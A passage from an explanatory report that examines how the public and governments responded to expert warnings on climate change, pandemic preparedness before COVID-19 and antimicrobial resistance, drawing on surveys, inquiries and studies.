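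Robert Brulle and colleagues combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 to compare the influences on public concern about climate change. They found that the economy and the arguments between party leaders had the most effect, and that new scientific information had very little. Press coverage also affected concern, but it largely followed what politicians were doing.

It is less clear whose cues Republicans responded to. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula examined decades of news coverage and found that Democratic politicians appeared in it more often than Republican doubters. They argue that many Republican voters became sceptical because they saw climate change as a Democratic cause. If this is right, Democratic leaders who campaigned on the issue helped widen the divide, even though they agreed with the scientists.

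### Why education did not close the gap

A 2012 study of 1,540 Americans by Dan Kahan and colleagues suggests that ignorance of science was not the main cause of the gap. The researchers measured how much science people knew and how well they handled numbers, then asked them to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. The people who scored highest on those two measures were slightly less worried than the rest.

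This average hid two opposite trends. People with egalitarian and community-minded values were slightly more worried if they knew more science, while people who favoured hierarchy and individual responsibility were less worried if they knew more. The two groups were therefore furthest apart at the highest levels of science literacy.

Kahan argues that one person's opinion has no effect on the climate but can affect friendships. Someone who disagrees with everyone at church or at work may damage those relationships if the question has become a test of loyalty. People therefore have a reason to use whatever skill they have to defend their group's view, and more skilled people defend it more effectively.

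Pew's 2026 survey shows a similar pattern for education. Among Democrats, 63 percent of those with a high-school education or less blamed human activity, compared with 90 percent of those with a postgraduate degree. Among Republicans, the figure was about one in five at every level of education. Forty-eight percent of Republicans with postgraduate degrees blamed natural patterns, compared with 29 percent of those with the least education.

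Later researchers have challenged Kahan's explanation more than his data. In a related experiment, Kahan's team had found that people good with numbers misread data on gun control to suit their politics. Emil Persson and colleagues repeated that experiment and did not get the same result. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that, across a wide range of disputed scientific questions, people who reasoned better generally held views closer to the scientists'. They found little sign that reasoning skill widened political divisions.

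Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) asked participants to judge arguments about climate change, and limited how much some of them could think by putting them under time pressure or having them hold other information in memory. Participants with more opportunity to reason gave judgments that fitted better with what they already believed about the climate. Once the researchers accounted for those prior beliefs, more reasoning did not increase the influence of political party on their judgments.

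A well-read Republican may have read different things. Someone who has spent twenty years following commentators who dispute the science can reason carefully from that material and still reach the wrong conclusion. Better science teaching or appeals to think harder would not do much about this. Changing such a person's mind would take different information, delivered by people Republicans trust.

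### Telling people that scientists agree

Many people do not know how much scientists agree about climate change. In an October 2012 Pew Research Center survey, 45 percent of Americans said scientists agreed that the Earth was warming because of human activity, and 43 percent said they did not. Among Democrats, 58 percent said scientists agreed, compared with 30 percent of Republicans. In the 2026 Yale and George Mason survey, 54 percent said most scientists think global warming is happening, and 25 percent thought there was a lot of disagreement among scientists.

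Europeans also underestimate the scientific consensus. Ipsos' *Have we had enough of climate experts?* reports that only 24 to 33 percent of people in Britain, France, Germany and Norway thought the vast majority of scientists agreed that humans were largely causing climate change. King's College London's *Public hugely underestimate scientific consensus on climate change* (2022) found that people in Britain guessed, on average, that 65 percent of climate scientists had reached this conclusion. It gives the correct figure as 99.9 percent, but that comes from a count of published papers. Surveys of climate scientists have generally found agreement of 90 percent or more, so the British guess was still far too low.

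Correcting this belief takes little effort, and researchers have tested ways to do it many times. The largest international test is an experiment by Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues (2024) with 10,527 people in 27 countries. Some participants read that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Others also read that 88 percent agree it is a crisis, and a control group read about something unrelated.

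Telling people that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change shifted their perception of that agreement by 0.47 standard deviations. It shifted their own beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10, and their worry by 0.05, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The message did not directly increase support for public action, and adding language about a crisis had no further effect.

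If half of a population starts above some level of belief and the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.47 standard deviations would put 68 percent above that level, and a shift of 0.10 would put 54 percent above it. Such gains could still be worthwhile for a sentence that takes almost no effort to repeat, especially as the message worked better on people who leaned right or had little trust in climate scientists. But participants read one message, with nobody contradicting it, and answered questions straight afterwards. Outside an experiment, they would soon meet someone with a reason to dispute the figure.

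### Countries with less division

Europeans underestimate scientific agreement on climate change much as Americans do, but more of them are worried. This suggests that not knowing what scientists think produces a lasting gap in concern mainly where a political movement gives people a reason to doubt scientists.

A 2018 study of about two dozen countries by Matthew Hornsey and colleagues suggests that a conservative outlook does not naturally lead people to reject climate science. Conservatives were much more sceptical about climate change than liberals in the United States, but the link between ideology and scepticism was weak or absent in most of the other countries. It tended to be stronger in countries with higher carbon emissions per person.

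Norway is a partial exception to the European pattern. In the King's survey, 61 percent of Norwegians said that human activities were the main cause of climate change, compared with 72 percent of Britons and Germans. Norwegians were also the least worried of the six nationalities surveyed. Norway is a major oil and gas producer, which fits Hornsey's finding about emissions, although one country is weak evidence.

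Most people in a country may accept that climate change is a threat without being alarmed by it. For the World Risk Poll, Gallup asked more than 143,000 people in 140 countries in 2025 whether climate change was a very serious threat, a somewhat serious threat or no threat to people in their country over the next 20 years. In China 84 percent called it a very or somewhat serious threat, but only 23 percent called it very serious. The figures in the United States were 71 percent and 51 percent. Acceptance and alarm were both widespread in Argentina, where most people already blamed human activity for climate change in 2007 and 2008, and 61 percent called the threat very serious in 2025.

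### What people think their neighbours believe

The same poll asked people how they thought most others in their country would answer. In high-income countries, 49 percent called the threat very serious, but only 20 percent thought most others in their country would, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Alone together* (2026). In the other income groups, the two figures were within five points of each other.

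| Country | Call the threat very serious (%) | Think most others do (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 69 | 36 |
| Portugal | 66 | 24 |
| Germany | 63 | 29 |
| United Kingdom | 53 | 15 |
| United States | 51 | 10 |
| France | 49 | 14 |
| China | 23 | 29 |

The Foundation describes this as a worried majority that believes itself a minority. This fairly describes Portugal, where two-thirds of people chose "very serious" and a quarter thought most others would, but it is doubtful for high-income countries as a group. If 49 percent of people call a threat very serious, a respondent who says most people do not is correct. The figures for France, Britain and the United States are also too close to half to prove much. When the poll's analysts combined "very" and "somewhat" serious, the gap in high-income countries shrank to three points, 79 against 76 percent.

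Peter Andre and colleagues surveyed people in 125 countries for a paper published in 2024, and 69 percent said they would give 1 percent of their income each month to fight global warming. On average, people guessed that only 43 percent of their compatriots would. Some of the 69 percent may have overstated their willingness to give, in which case the guesses were more accurate than they appear.

People have few chances to learn what others think about climate change. In the 2026 survey by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, 69 percent of Americans said they rarely or never discussed global warming with family and friends. Only 39 percent heard about it in the media at least once a month, down from a peak of 57 percent a few years earlier.

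In a 2019 study, Matto Mildenberger and Dustin Tingley found that people supported climate policy more after learning that others were more concerned than they had thought. The Foundation therefore recommends telling people about their neighbours' concern, but acknowledges that researchers have hardly tested whether the effect lasts. Results from similar messages suggest the effect would be small. Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues tried eleven short messages and exercises on about 59,000 people in 63 countries, and the most effective raised belief in climate change by about two points out of 100.

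### Is the remaining gap about priority?

The gap in belief between Democrats and scientists has almost closed. In Gallup's poll, 90 percent of Democrats attributed warming to human activity, about the same as the 87 percent of AAAS members who did in 2014. A smaller gap remains in how serious they consider the problem, with 63 percent of Democrats calling climate change a very big problem in Pew's 2026 polling. Democrats have also become less hopeful. According to Kennedy and Pula, 69 percent think the world will not do enough to avoid the worst effects, up from 51 percent in 2022.

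The Foundation similarly concludes that in rich countries in general, concern is no longer the limiting factor it once was, but its own figures give some reason to doubt this. The share of people in high-income countries who call the threat very serious fell from 54 percent in 2019 to 49 percent in 2025. In eight of these countries, including Britain, Spain and Canada, it has fallen by at least ten points since 2023. The gap between scientists and the public over how serious the threat is can therefore reopen even where most people have accepted the science for years.

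Among Republicans the gap is still one of belief. Only 21 percent blame human activity for climate change in Pew's survey, about the same as in 2016. Telling them what their neighbours think is unlikely to help, because many already judge this fairly accurately. Only 14 percent of Republicans see climate change as a very big problem, so those who assume that most other Republicans do not are right.

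## Pandemic preparedness: warnings before COVID-19 and how they were received

Unlike climate scientists, experts on infectious disease faced no organised campaign against their conclusions. Before 2020, governments agreed that another pandemic would come, listed it among the gravest risks they faced and ran exercises to prepare for it. Most were still short of tests, masks and workable plans when COVID-19 arrived. The pandemic caused about 22 million more deaths than normal worldwide, according to the first report of Britain's COVID-19 public inquiry (Hallett, 2024, *Module 1 report*).

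### Who warned, and what they predicted

In 1992 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, published *Emerging Infections*. The biologist Joshua Lederberg and the virologist Robert Shope, who led the committee, thought antibiotics and vaccines had made the country complacent. They expected new diseases to keep appearing as people travelled more, cleared more land and neglected public health services. They did not claim to know which disease would come next or when.

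The World Health Organization (WHO) concentrated on influenza. It published a pandemic plan in 1999 and urged every government to write its own. In 2018 it added "Disease X" to its research priorities as a placeholder for a pathogen nobody had yet identified.

More warnings followed the Ebola epidemic that killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2013 and 2016. An independent panel concluded in 2015 that the WHO could not run a full emergency response and needed a $100 million contingency fund. Bill Gates, who funds much global health research, said in a talk that year that if anything killed more than 10 million people in the next few decades, it would probably be a highly infectious virus rather than a war. In January 2016 a commission convened by the US National Academy of Medicine estimated that pandemics would cost the world an average of $60 billion a year and proposed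 spending $4.5 billion a year to prevent them.

Three months before doctors in Wuhan noticed the first COVID-19 cases, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board published the best-known warning, *A World at Risk* (2019). The board's 15 political leaders, agency heads and scientists described "a very real threat" of a fast-moving respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 percent of the world economy.

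### Safe bets and testable claims

Most of these forecasts were likely to come true. Hallett lists influenza pandemics that began in 1918, 1957, 1968, 1977 and 2009. If pandemics strike at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in any 20 years is about 62 percent (1 − e^(−20×5/102)), so anyone who knew those five dates could have predicted a pandemic within a generation and probably been right. But such a forecast gives a finance minister no reason to spend money on preparedness this year rather than next.

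The Board estimated how many people a disease like the 1918 influenza would kill today, but did not say when such a disease might appear. The 1918 pandemic killed up to 50 million people, or 2.8 percent of the world's population, and the same share today would be more than 200 million. The Board's lower figure is close to a 2006 estimate by Christopher Murray and colleagues, who used death records from 1918 to 1920 and adjusted for today's higher incomes.

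Some journalists left out the conditions attached to the Board's warning. The Board had written that a traveller could now reach any part of the world in under 36 hours, but Vavra (2019), in *World unprepared for global pandemic that could wipe out 80 million people*, reported that a pandemic could kill 80 million people in that time, which no known disease could do.

Virologists who studied coronaviruses made narrower predictions after SARS, a severe respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus, killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003. In 2007 Vincent Cheng and colleagues in Hong Kong called the SARS-like viruses in horseshoe bats, combined with the eating of wild mammals in southern China, a "time bomb". In March 2019 four scientists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology wrote that future outbreaks of this kind would very probably originate in bats, and that China was a likely place for them. Scientists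 still dispute how the COVID-19 virus reached people, but it is a SARS-like coronavirus, its closest known relatives live in bats, and the first known cases were in Wuhan. Neither group of researchers predicted when an outbreak would come or whether it would spread worldwide.

The Board also made verifiable claims about preparedness at the time. It reported that only a third of countries had the capacities that international health rules required, that no country had fully financed its national plan, and that the WHO's contingency fund, which the 2015 panel had asked for, was empty.

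Forecasts of the economic damage from a pandemic were too low. The World Bank had estimated that a pandemic as bad as 1918 would cost up to 4.8 percent of world output and a moderate one 2.2 percent. COVID-19 was less deadly than the 1918 influenza, but world output in 2020 fell about 6 percent short of what the International Monetary Fund had forecast that January. The estimates were low partly because few planners had imagined governments closing much of their economies. George Osborne, who ran the British Treasury from 2010 to 2016, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he knew of no Western finance ministry that had planned for people staying at home for months.

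### Fear of Ebola

Americans could be very frightened of infectious disease. In the autumn of 2014, doctors diagnosed Ebola in four people in the United States, one of whom died. By comparison, influenza killed about 50,000 Americans that winter. In an October poll by the Harvard School of Public Health, about half of Americans were worried about a large Ebola outbreak in the country within a year. When Gallup asked in November for the country's most urgent health problem, 17 percent named Ebola, more than named cancer or obesity.

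As with many hazards, the public worried more about Ebola than experts did. Ebola scores high on both dread and unfamiliarity, but health officials pointed out that it spreads only through contact with body fluids. In a CBS News poll, 80 percent of Americans wanted to quarantine people returning from West Africa, although medical experts generally opposed this for people without symptoms.

The fear did not last or turn into a demand for better preparation. Infectious disease was not among the 18 issues that the Pew Research Center asked Americans to rate as government priorities in January 2019. Leaders' concern faded too. Each year the World Economic Forum asks several hundred people in business, government and universities to rate global risks. They ranked infectious disease second by impact in the 2015 report, just after the Ebola epidemic peaked, and tenth in the 2020 report, which came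 out as the new virus was spreading in Wuhan.

### How the money rose and fell

In 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board described "a cycle of panic and neglect", in which efforts to prepare for pandemics increase during a serious threat and lapse once it subsides. SARS killed 44 people in Canada, and Ontario afterwards bought about 55 million high-grade masks. In 2017 the province's auditor found that more than 80 percent of the pallets in its emergency stockpile were past their expiry date. In Texas, Peter Hotez and colleagues had developed a SARS vaccine by 2016 but could not find the money to test it in people.

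The US Congress approved about $5.4 billion in emergency money for Ebola in December 2014. When the Zika virus spread in 2016, the Obama administration asked for $1.9 billion more. Congress took until September to provide $1.1 billion, and in the meantime officials moved about $510 million from Ebola to Zika. By early 2018 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was planning to scale back its epidemic prevention work in 39 of 49 countries because the Ebola money was running out, though Congress later replaced some of it.

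Regular budgets shrank with less attention. The CDC's grants to help states prepare for emergencies fell from about $940 million in 2002, after the anthrax attacks, to about $675 million in 2019, a cut of about half after inflation. Pandemic preparedness received about $374 million in international health aid in 2019, under 1 percent of the total.

The Board estimated that most countries could reach an acceptable standard for $1 to $2 per person a year, or roughly $8 billion to $15 billion worldwide. The return depends on how well preparation works. If it halved the $3 trillion that the World Bank estimated a severe pandemic would cost, the spending would pay for itself as long as the chance of such a pandemic was above about 1 percent a year. If it prevented only a tenth of the loss, the chance would have to be above about 5 percent. These sums leave out the value of lives saved, which would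 strengthen the case considerably.

### What voters reward

Politicians may neglect preparation because it wins them no votes. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared presidential election results in American counties with federal spending on natural disasters there. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief but not for preparedness. *Disaster Relief Helps the Incumbent* (Malhotra, 2012), which describes the same data for 1988 to 2004, reports that doubling relief payments before an election raised the party's share of the vote by about half a percentage point.

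The researchers estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and about $200 million a year on preparedness.

The study is weaker evidence about pandemics than its frequent citation suggests. It covers disasters such as floods and storms, which hit only some counties, while a pandemic reaches every voter. Preparedness spending was also so small that many voters could not have noticed it, and they might respond differently to a large programme.

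In 2019, Sean Gailmard and John Patty used a mathematical model to show that voters may fail to reward prevention even if they want it, so those who ignore it are not necessarily short-sighted. Voters can see that a politician has spent money, but if no disaster follows, they cannot tell whether the spending was necessary. They faced this problem after the influenza threats of 1976, 2005 and 2009 turned out milder than many had feared.

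### Two exercises

In October 2016, more than 950 people from the British government, health services, local emergency groups and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic. The scenario began in the pandemic's seventh week, with up to half the population affected and 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The organisers concluded that the country's plans and capacity were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic.

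The exercise did change one plan. Officials asked Jeremy Hunt, then the health secretary, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country to save more lives elsewhere. He refused, and the officials wrote new rules for making such decisions.

In 2017 ministers set up a board to act on the other lessons, but it did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while civil servants were preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. By June 2020, three months into the first lockdown, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. Hallett notes that the programme was behind schedule before the Brexit work took priority. Some former ministers told her that the Brexit work had helped, because it brought in about 15,000 extra staff and improved knowledge of medical supply chains.

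The American exercise came too late to change much. In August 2019 the Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion with 19 federal agencies and 12 states. In the scenario, tourists brought a new influenza home from China, and it infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000, a toll COVID-19 had reached by May 2021. Officials concluded in a draft report that October that the government had too little money for a response, agencies were unsure who was in charge, and the country could not make enough masks.

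Neither government published its findings at the time. The *New York Times* revealed the American draft in March 2020. In Britain, the association that represents local councils obtained the Cygnus report only after another organisation went to court in 2020.

### Planning for the wrong disease

Hallett's main criticism is that Britain prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its risk assessments included two kinds of infectious disease, influenza and everything else:

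| Assessment | Deaths from pandemic influenza | Deaths from another new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Britain's 2019 figure for deaths from a disease other than influenza was meant to be a reasonable worst case. By June 2023, COVID-19 had killed more than 225,000 people there, over a thousand times that figure. The health department had modelled the figure on SARS, which spread poorly. Its expert advisers had said they could not estimate the likelihood or impact of a larger outbreak, but the planners treated the figure as the limit.

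A deeper flaw in Britain's 2011 influenza strategy was that it was mostly about coping with deaths, because officials doubted that they could stop a new virus from spreading. They assumed that half the population would have symptoms and that up to 2.5 percent of those would die, or up to 837,500 people in a population of 67 million. When ministers said that Britain was well prepared, they meant that it could manage a disaster on this scale, which most listeners would not have guessed.

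In February 2016 British officials held Exercise Alice, which simulated an outbreak of MERS, a deadlier relative of SARS. They discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during its 2015 outbreak. They also listed 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation, but the health department did not assign the actions to anyone. South Korea, meanwhile, built a network of laboratories that could expand testing quickly, and used it in January 2020.

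Influenza was, and still is, the most predictable pandemic threat, and experts across the Western world had said so before COVID-19. Jimmy Whitworth and Charlotte Hammer, who advised the Inquiry on infectious disease, said it would be unreasonable to expect full preparation for a pandemic the size of COVID-19 from an unknown pathogen. But Whitworth also called a coronavirus pandemic a "reasonable bet" before 2020, and testing, contact tracing and isolation would have been useful against many diseases.

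### The countries rated best prepared

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. South Korea was ninth and New Zealand 35th. The index warned that no country was fully prepared, and the average score was about 40.

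Within months, the Global Health Security Index's ranking of countries by preparedness looked wrong. Tess Aitken and colleagues found in 2020 that countries with higher scores had reported more COVID-19 cases and deaths per person. But high-scoring countries tend to be rich, and rich countries have older populations and count deaths more completely. Both differences would produce this pattern even if preparation helped. Suppose the disease kills 5 percent of infected people over 65 and 0.1 percent of everyone else. If everyone caught it, a country where 20 percent of people are over 65 would lose 1.08 percent of its population, and one where 3 percent are would lose 0.25 percent. If the first country recorded all its deaths and the second only a third, the first would report a death rate about 13 times as high.

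In 2022 Thomas Bollyky and colleagues published a larger study in the *Lancet* that adjusted for age and other differences among 177 countries. They still found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infections or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, including some of the index's compilers, compared the scores with excess deaths, which include deaths missing from official counts, and adjusted for age. They found that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths, though the United States remained an exception.

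The compilers had an interest in that result, but their method addresses the most obvious problems in the early comparisons. The index probably measured useful things, such as laboratories and trained staff, but not whether leaders would use them or the public would cooperate. It was a poor guide to how any one country would fare, and British ministers took comfort from rankings like it. Matt Hancock, health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, told the Inquiry that officials had assured him Britain was among the best-placed countries in the world.

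### Experts, governments and the public

The public had little part in this failure before 2020. People were not rejecting the experts' warnings, and in Britain they could not have known what officials had learned from Cygnus. The clearest gap was between the risks governments accepted and the preparations they paid for. In February 2017 Theresa May, then prime minister, told a committee of ministers that pandemic influenza was the greatest risk the country faced. The committee never met again. She agreed with the experts about how serious the problem was, but her government did not make it a priority.

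Voters may have contributed indirectly by giving politicians little reason to spend on preparedness. Because no candidate campaigned on the issue and lost, the voters' influence is hard to separate from the politicians' own choices.

The experts were also divided. Virologists who worked on coronaviruses were worried about the family that the pandemic virus came from, while the committees that advised the British government mostly answered officials' questions, which were largely about influenza. Many witnesses told Hallett that "groupthink" was to blame, and she agreed in part, holding that it affected officials, experts and ministers. Claas Kirchhelle, a historian of public health who gave evidence, rejected this explanation, arguing that people inside the system knew its weaknesses well and that officials had failed to act on the warnings.

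## Antimicrobial resistance: why few people recognise the problem

Antimicrobial resistance is the ability of microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them. Unlike a future pandemic, which governments could put off preparing for because it had not yet begun, resistance already contributes to several million deaths a year. Yet in 2024 four in ten French adults said they had never heard of antibiotic resistance.

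### How resistance spreads and why records hide it

Bacteria multiply quickly, and occasionally a random mutation lets one survive an antibiotic. Whenever a patient takes the drug, whether or not they need it, the susceptible bacteria die and the resistant ones multiply with less competition. Many resistance genes sit on small loops of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, even between species. Farmers add to the problem by giving antibiotics to livestock, sometimes only to speed growth. Thomas Van Boeckel and colleagues estimated in 2019 that 73 percent of the antimicrobials sold worldwide go to animals raised for food.

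Death statistics rarely show the role of antimicrobial resistance, because by international convention each death has a single underlying cause. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a cancer patient who gets a bloodstream infection through a chemotherapy line and dies of sepsis, in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. The statistics count that death as cancer. They count a death from pneumonia as pneumonia, but don't record whether the antibiotics failed.

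### Counting the deaths

Researchers have to estimate the number of deaths from antimicrobial resistance in steps. They start with the number of deaths that involved infection, then work out the share due to each type of infection and the share of those due to each bacterium. Next they estimate how often that bacterium resists each drug, and how much more likely a resistant infection is to kill.

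The total also depends on what would have happened without resistance. Suppose 200 patients with resistant infections die, but 150 of them would have died even if the drugs had worked. Resistance caused the other 50 deaths, which researchers call "attributable" to it. They call all 200 "associated" with it, because none would have occurred without the infections.

The first worldwide study, *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019* (2022), estimated 1.27 million attributable and 4.95 million associated deaths. Naghavi and colleagues revised the 2019 figures slightly and added other years:

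| Year | Attributable deaths (millions) | Associated deaths (millions) | Attributable deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.06 | 4.78 | 19.8 |
| 2019 | 1.20 | 4.94 | 15.5 |
| 2021 | 1.14 | 4.71 | 14.5 |
| 2050 (forecast) | 1.91 | 8.22 | 20.4 |

In 2021, about 4.71 million deaths were associated with antimicrobial resistance, and 1.14 million of those were attributable to it. This implies that a resistant infection is on average about a third more likely to kill than a treatable one (1/(1 − 1.14/4.71) ≈ 1.32).

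The number of deaths barely changed between 1990 and 2019 because large changes cancelled out. Population growth and ageing would have added about 2.5 million associated deaths a year, and more widespread resistance would have added another 675,000. But deaths from sepsis became much rarer, which reduced the total by about 3.1 million. Between 1990 and 2021, attributable deaths fell by 60 percent among children under five, helped by vaccines and cleaner water, but rose by about 90 percent among people aged 70 and over. Ageing and population growth also account for most of the forecast increase in deaths. After adjusting for age, the forecast death rate falls by 2050.

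These estimates are less certain than their decimal places suggest. The step that finds hidden sepsis deaths relies on detailed records from only 23 countries, and the forecast leaves out new resistant strains that might emerge.

Measurements of resistance itself have similar gaps. WHO's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025) draws on more than 23 million confirmed infections in 104 countries. PAHO's *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025) reports that one in six infections in 2023 was resistant, and that resistance had risen since 2018 in over 40 percent of the drug-bacterium combinations WHO tracks. In South-East Asia and the Eastern Mediterranean, one in three infections was resistant. But *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025* reports that 48 percent of countries sent no data for 2023, and about half of those that did lacked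 the systems to produce reliable figures.

Poor data can make resistance look more common than it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients in a district have a resistant infection. A laboratory that tests everyone will find 10 percent resistance. If doctors instead send samples only from 200 patients who failed to recover on the first drug, and 90 of those have a resistant infection, the laboratory will find 45 percent.

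### The 10 million figure

The best-known figure on antimicrobial resistance comes from a 2014 review for the British government, led by the economist Jim O'Neill, which projected that resistance could kill 10 million people a year by 2050, up from about 700,000 at the time. Politicians, journalists and scientists have quoted the projection ever since, usually without mentioning its assumptions.

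In *Will 10 Million People Die a Year due to Antimicrobial Resistance* (2016), the infection specialists de Kraker, Stewardson and Harbarth traced the figure of 10 million to a model by the consultancy KPMG. The model began with bloodstream infections reported by a network of European hospitals. Large specialist hospitals were more likely to belong to the network, but KPMG applied the network's infection rates to whole populations, including those outside Europe. To estimate other kinds of infection, it used ratios from two small studies. One included 12 resistant *Klebsiella* bloodstream infections in Brooklyn, and the other included four bloodstream infections with MRSA, a resistant form of *Staphylococcus aureus*, at a hospital in Spain.

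KPMG then assumed that resistance would jump by 40 percentage points and stay there, that the number of infections would double, and that each infection would remain as deadly. De Kraker and colleagues found no evidence for this scenario, and noted that death rates from sepsis were already falling. The review gave no range of uncertainty, and the estimate had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. But O'Neill's team called its numbers "broad brush estimates" and expected academics to improve on them.

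The newer forecast by Naghavi and colleagues is that resistance will cause 1.91 million deaths in 2050, about a fifth of O'Neill's figure. They also forecast 8.22 million deaths associated with resistance, but the lower number is closer to what O'Neill's figure measured, because KPMG's model multiplied infections by the extra deaths that resistance causes. This is still only a rough comparison, since O'Neill's team included HIV and malaria, while Naghavi and colleagues covered many more kinds of bacteria.

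De Kraker and colleagues agreed that resistance was urgent, but feared that unreliable numbers would undermine efforts against it. So far the 10 million projection has probably helped more than it has hurt, at least with governments. Naghavi and colleagues credit it with helping to make resistance a global priority, and the WHO adopted a global plan in 2015 and the UN held its first high-level meeting on the subject in 2016. But accuracy has suffered. A 2026 review, *Synergistic potential of probiotics and bacteriophages in combating multidrug-resistant microbial infections*, still gives the projection beside the newer estimates. It also credits the World Bank with a forecast that resistance could cost $100 trillion by 2030, which is the O'Neill review's figure for the total loss by 2050.

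### What the public knows

In 2015, WHO surveyed 9,772 people in 12 countries, mostly poor or middle-income, through online and street interviews (WHO 2015). WHO does not claim that the results represent the world. According to AVMA's *Survey* (2016), 70 percent had heard the term "antibiotic resistance", but the share ranged from 22 percent in Egypt to 89 percent in Mexico.

In the WHO survey, 76 percent of respondents thought that the body becomes resistant to antibiotics, when in fact the bacteria do. Wellcome, a British medical charity, had found the same mistake in interviews in English cities that year. The mistake makes resistance look like a problem only for people who take too many antibiotics. Among the WHO's respondents, 44 percent thought it affected only people who take antibiotics regularly, and 66 percent thought that anyone who took them as prescribed was safe. Both beliefs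 are wrong, because anyone can catch a resistant infection from someone else.

In India, 75 percent of respondents called resistance one of the world's biggest problems, but 72 percent believed experts would solve it before it became too serious. Across the 12 countries surveyed, 57 percent felt there was little they could do about it.

European surveys show slow improvement. ECDC, the European Union's disease-control agency, reports that the share of Europeans who knew that antibiotics do not kill viruses rose from 36 percent in 2009 to 43 percent in 2016. In the 2022 survey, about half still thought that antibiotics kill viruses (IEU Monitoring, 2022). The newest figures are from France, where in 2024 two in five adults did not know that antibiotics are useless against flu, and just over a quarter thought that the body becomes resistant (Opatowski, Fegueux and Randriamampianina, 2025, in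 *Antibiotic Resistance*). That last figure is far below the WHO's 76 percent, but the two surveys covered different countries and may have worded the question differently.

Resistance also lacks most of what makes other hazards alarming. Its victims are known as statistics rather than as individuals, and no single event has focused attention on it. An unnecessary prescription reassures the patient, while most of the harm falls on strangers. But the patient bears some of the harm too. Ceire Costelloe and colleagues pooled studies of primary care patients in 2010 and found that people who had recently taken antibiotics for a urinary infection had about 2.5 times the odds of carrying resistant bacteria two months later. Few campaigns have emphasised this, although it gives people a selfish reason to be careful.

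### Changing the name

Some researchers blame the name. In *Existing terminology related to antimicrobial resistance fails to evoke risk perceptions* (2023), Krockow, Cheng and colleagues asked 237 Americans and 924 Britons to rate how risky 40 health terms sounded, and later tested which ones they remembered. "AMR" and "antimicrobial resistance" scored poorly on both. Of the six names for the problem, "antibiotic resistance" did best, followed by "drug-resistant infections", which Wellcome had recommended in 2019 after testing messages in seven countries.

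A name that sounds riskier may still not change what people do. In *Differing terminology used to describe antimicrobial resistance can influence comprehension*, Grailey, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) showed 4,296 British adults one of four posters that differed only in their titles: "Antimicrobial Resistance - AMR", "Superbugs", "Antibiotic Resistance" or "The Antibiotic Crisis". Members of the public had helped to choose the alternatives. "Antibiotic Resistance" produced the highest average agreement with statements about how serious the problem was, at 85 percent, but every group scored over 80 percent, so the title made a difference of less than five points.

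None of the titles tested made people less likely to say they would ask for antibiotics for a cough and sore throat. The titles "Antibiotic Resistance" and "The Antibiotic Crisis" reduced the number who said they would stop a course early, but the researchers asked this only of people who had said they would request the drugs.

The benefit of finishing every course is also doubtful. In its survey, the WHO counted the belief that people should stop taking antibiotics when they feel better as a misconception. But in 2017 Martin Llewelyn and colleagues argued in the *BMJ* that taking antibiotics for longer than necessary encourages resistance, and that there was little evidence that stopping early does. If they are right, some campaigns have given people the wrong advice.

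### Whether the public needs to be alarmed

In countries where people need a prescription, doctors decide how many antibiotics people take, so doctors may be easier to influence than patients. In 2014 England's chief medical officer wrote to family doctors in about half of 1,581 practices that prescribed unusually many antibiotics, telling them that 80 percent of practices in their area prescribed fewer. Michael Hallsworth and colleagues reported in 2016 that these practices prescribed 3.3 percent less over the next six months than those that received no letter, or about 73,000 fewer prescriptions. In the second part of the trial, the researchers sent practices leaflets and posters for patients, but these had no detectable effect.

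Stronger pressure on doctors has larger effects. In a trial published in 2016, Daniella Meeker and colleagues studied antibiotic prescribing in 47 American practices for respiratory illnesses that antibiotics do not treat. Some doctors received a monthly email comparing them with the colleagues who prescribed least, and their prescribing rate fell from 19.9 to 3.7 percent of visits. The rate also fell in comparison practices that received no help, from 24.1 to 13.1 percent, so the researchers attributed a reduction of about 5 percentage points to the emails. Requiring doctors to write a justification in the patient's record reduced prescribing by about 7 points relative to the comparison practices.

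The best case for a public campaign comes from France. In 2002 the French health insurance system began a yearly winter campaign with the slogan "Antibiotics are not automatic". Elifsu Sabuncu and colleagues found that winter antibiotic prescriptions per person had fallen by 26.5 percent by 2007. There was no comparison group, and the programme also trained doctors and gave them rapid tests for strep throat, so the whole fall cannot be attributed to the advertising. Still, people could accept the slogan's message, that they might not need a drug, without understanding resistance. This may explain how France cut its prescriptions even though 41 percent of its adults had still not heard of antibiotic resistance in 2024.

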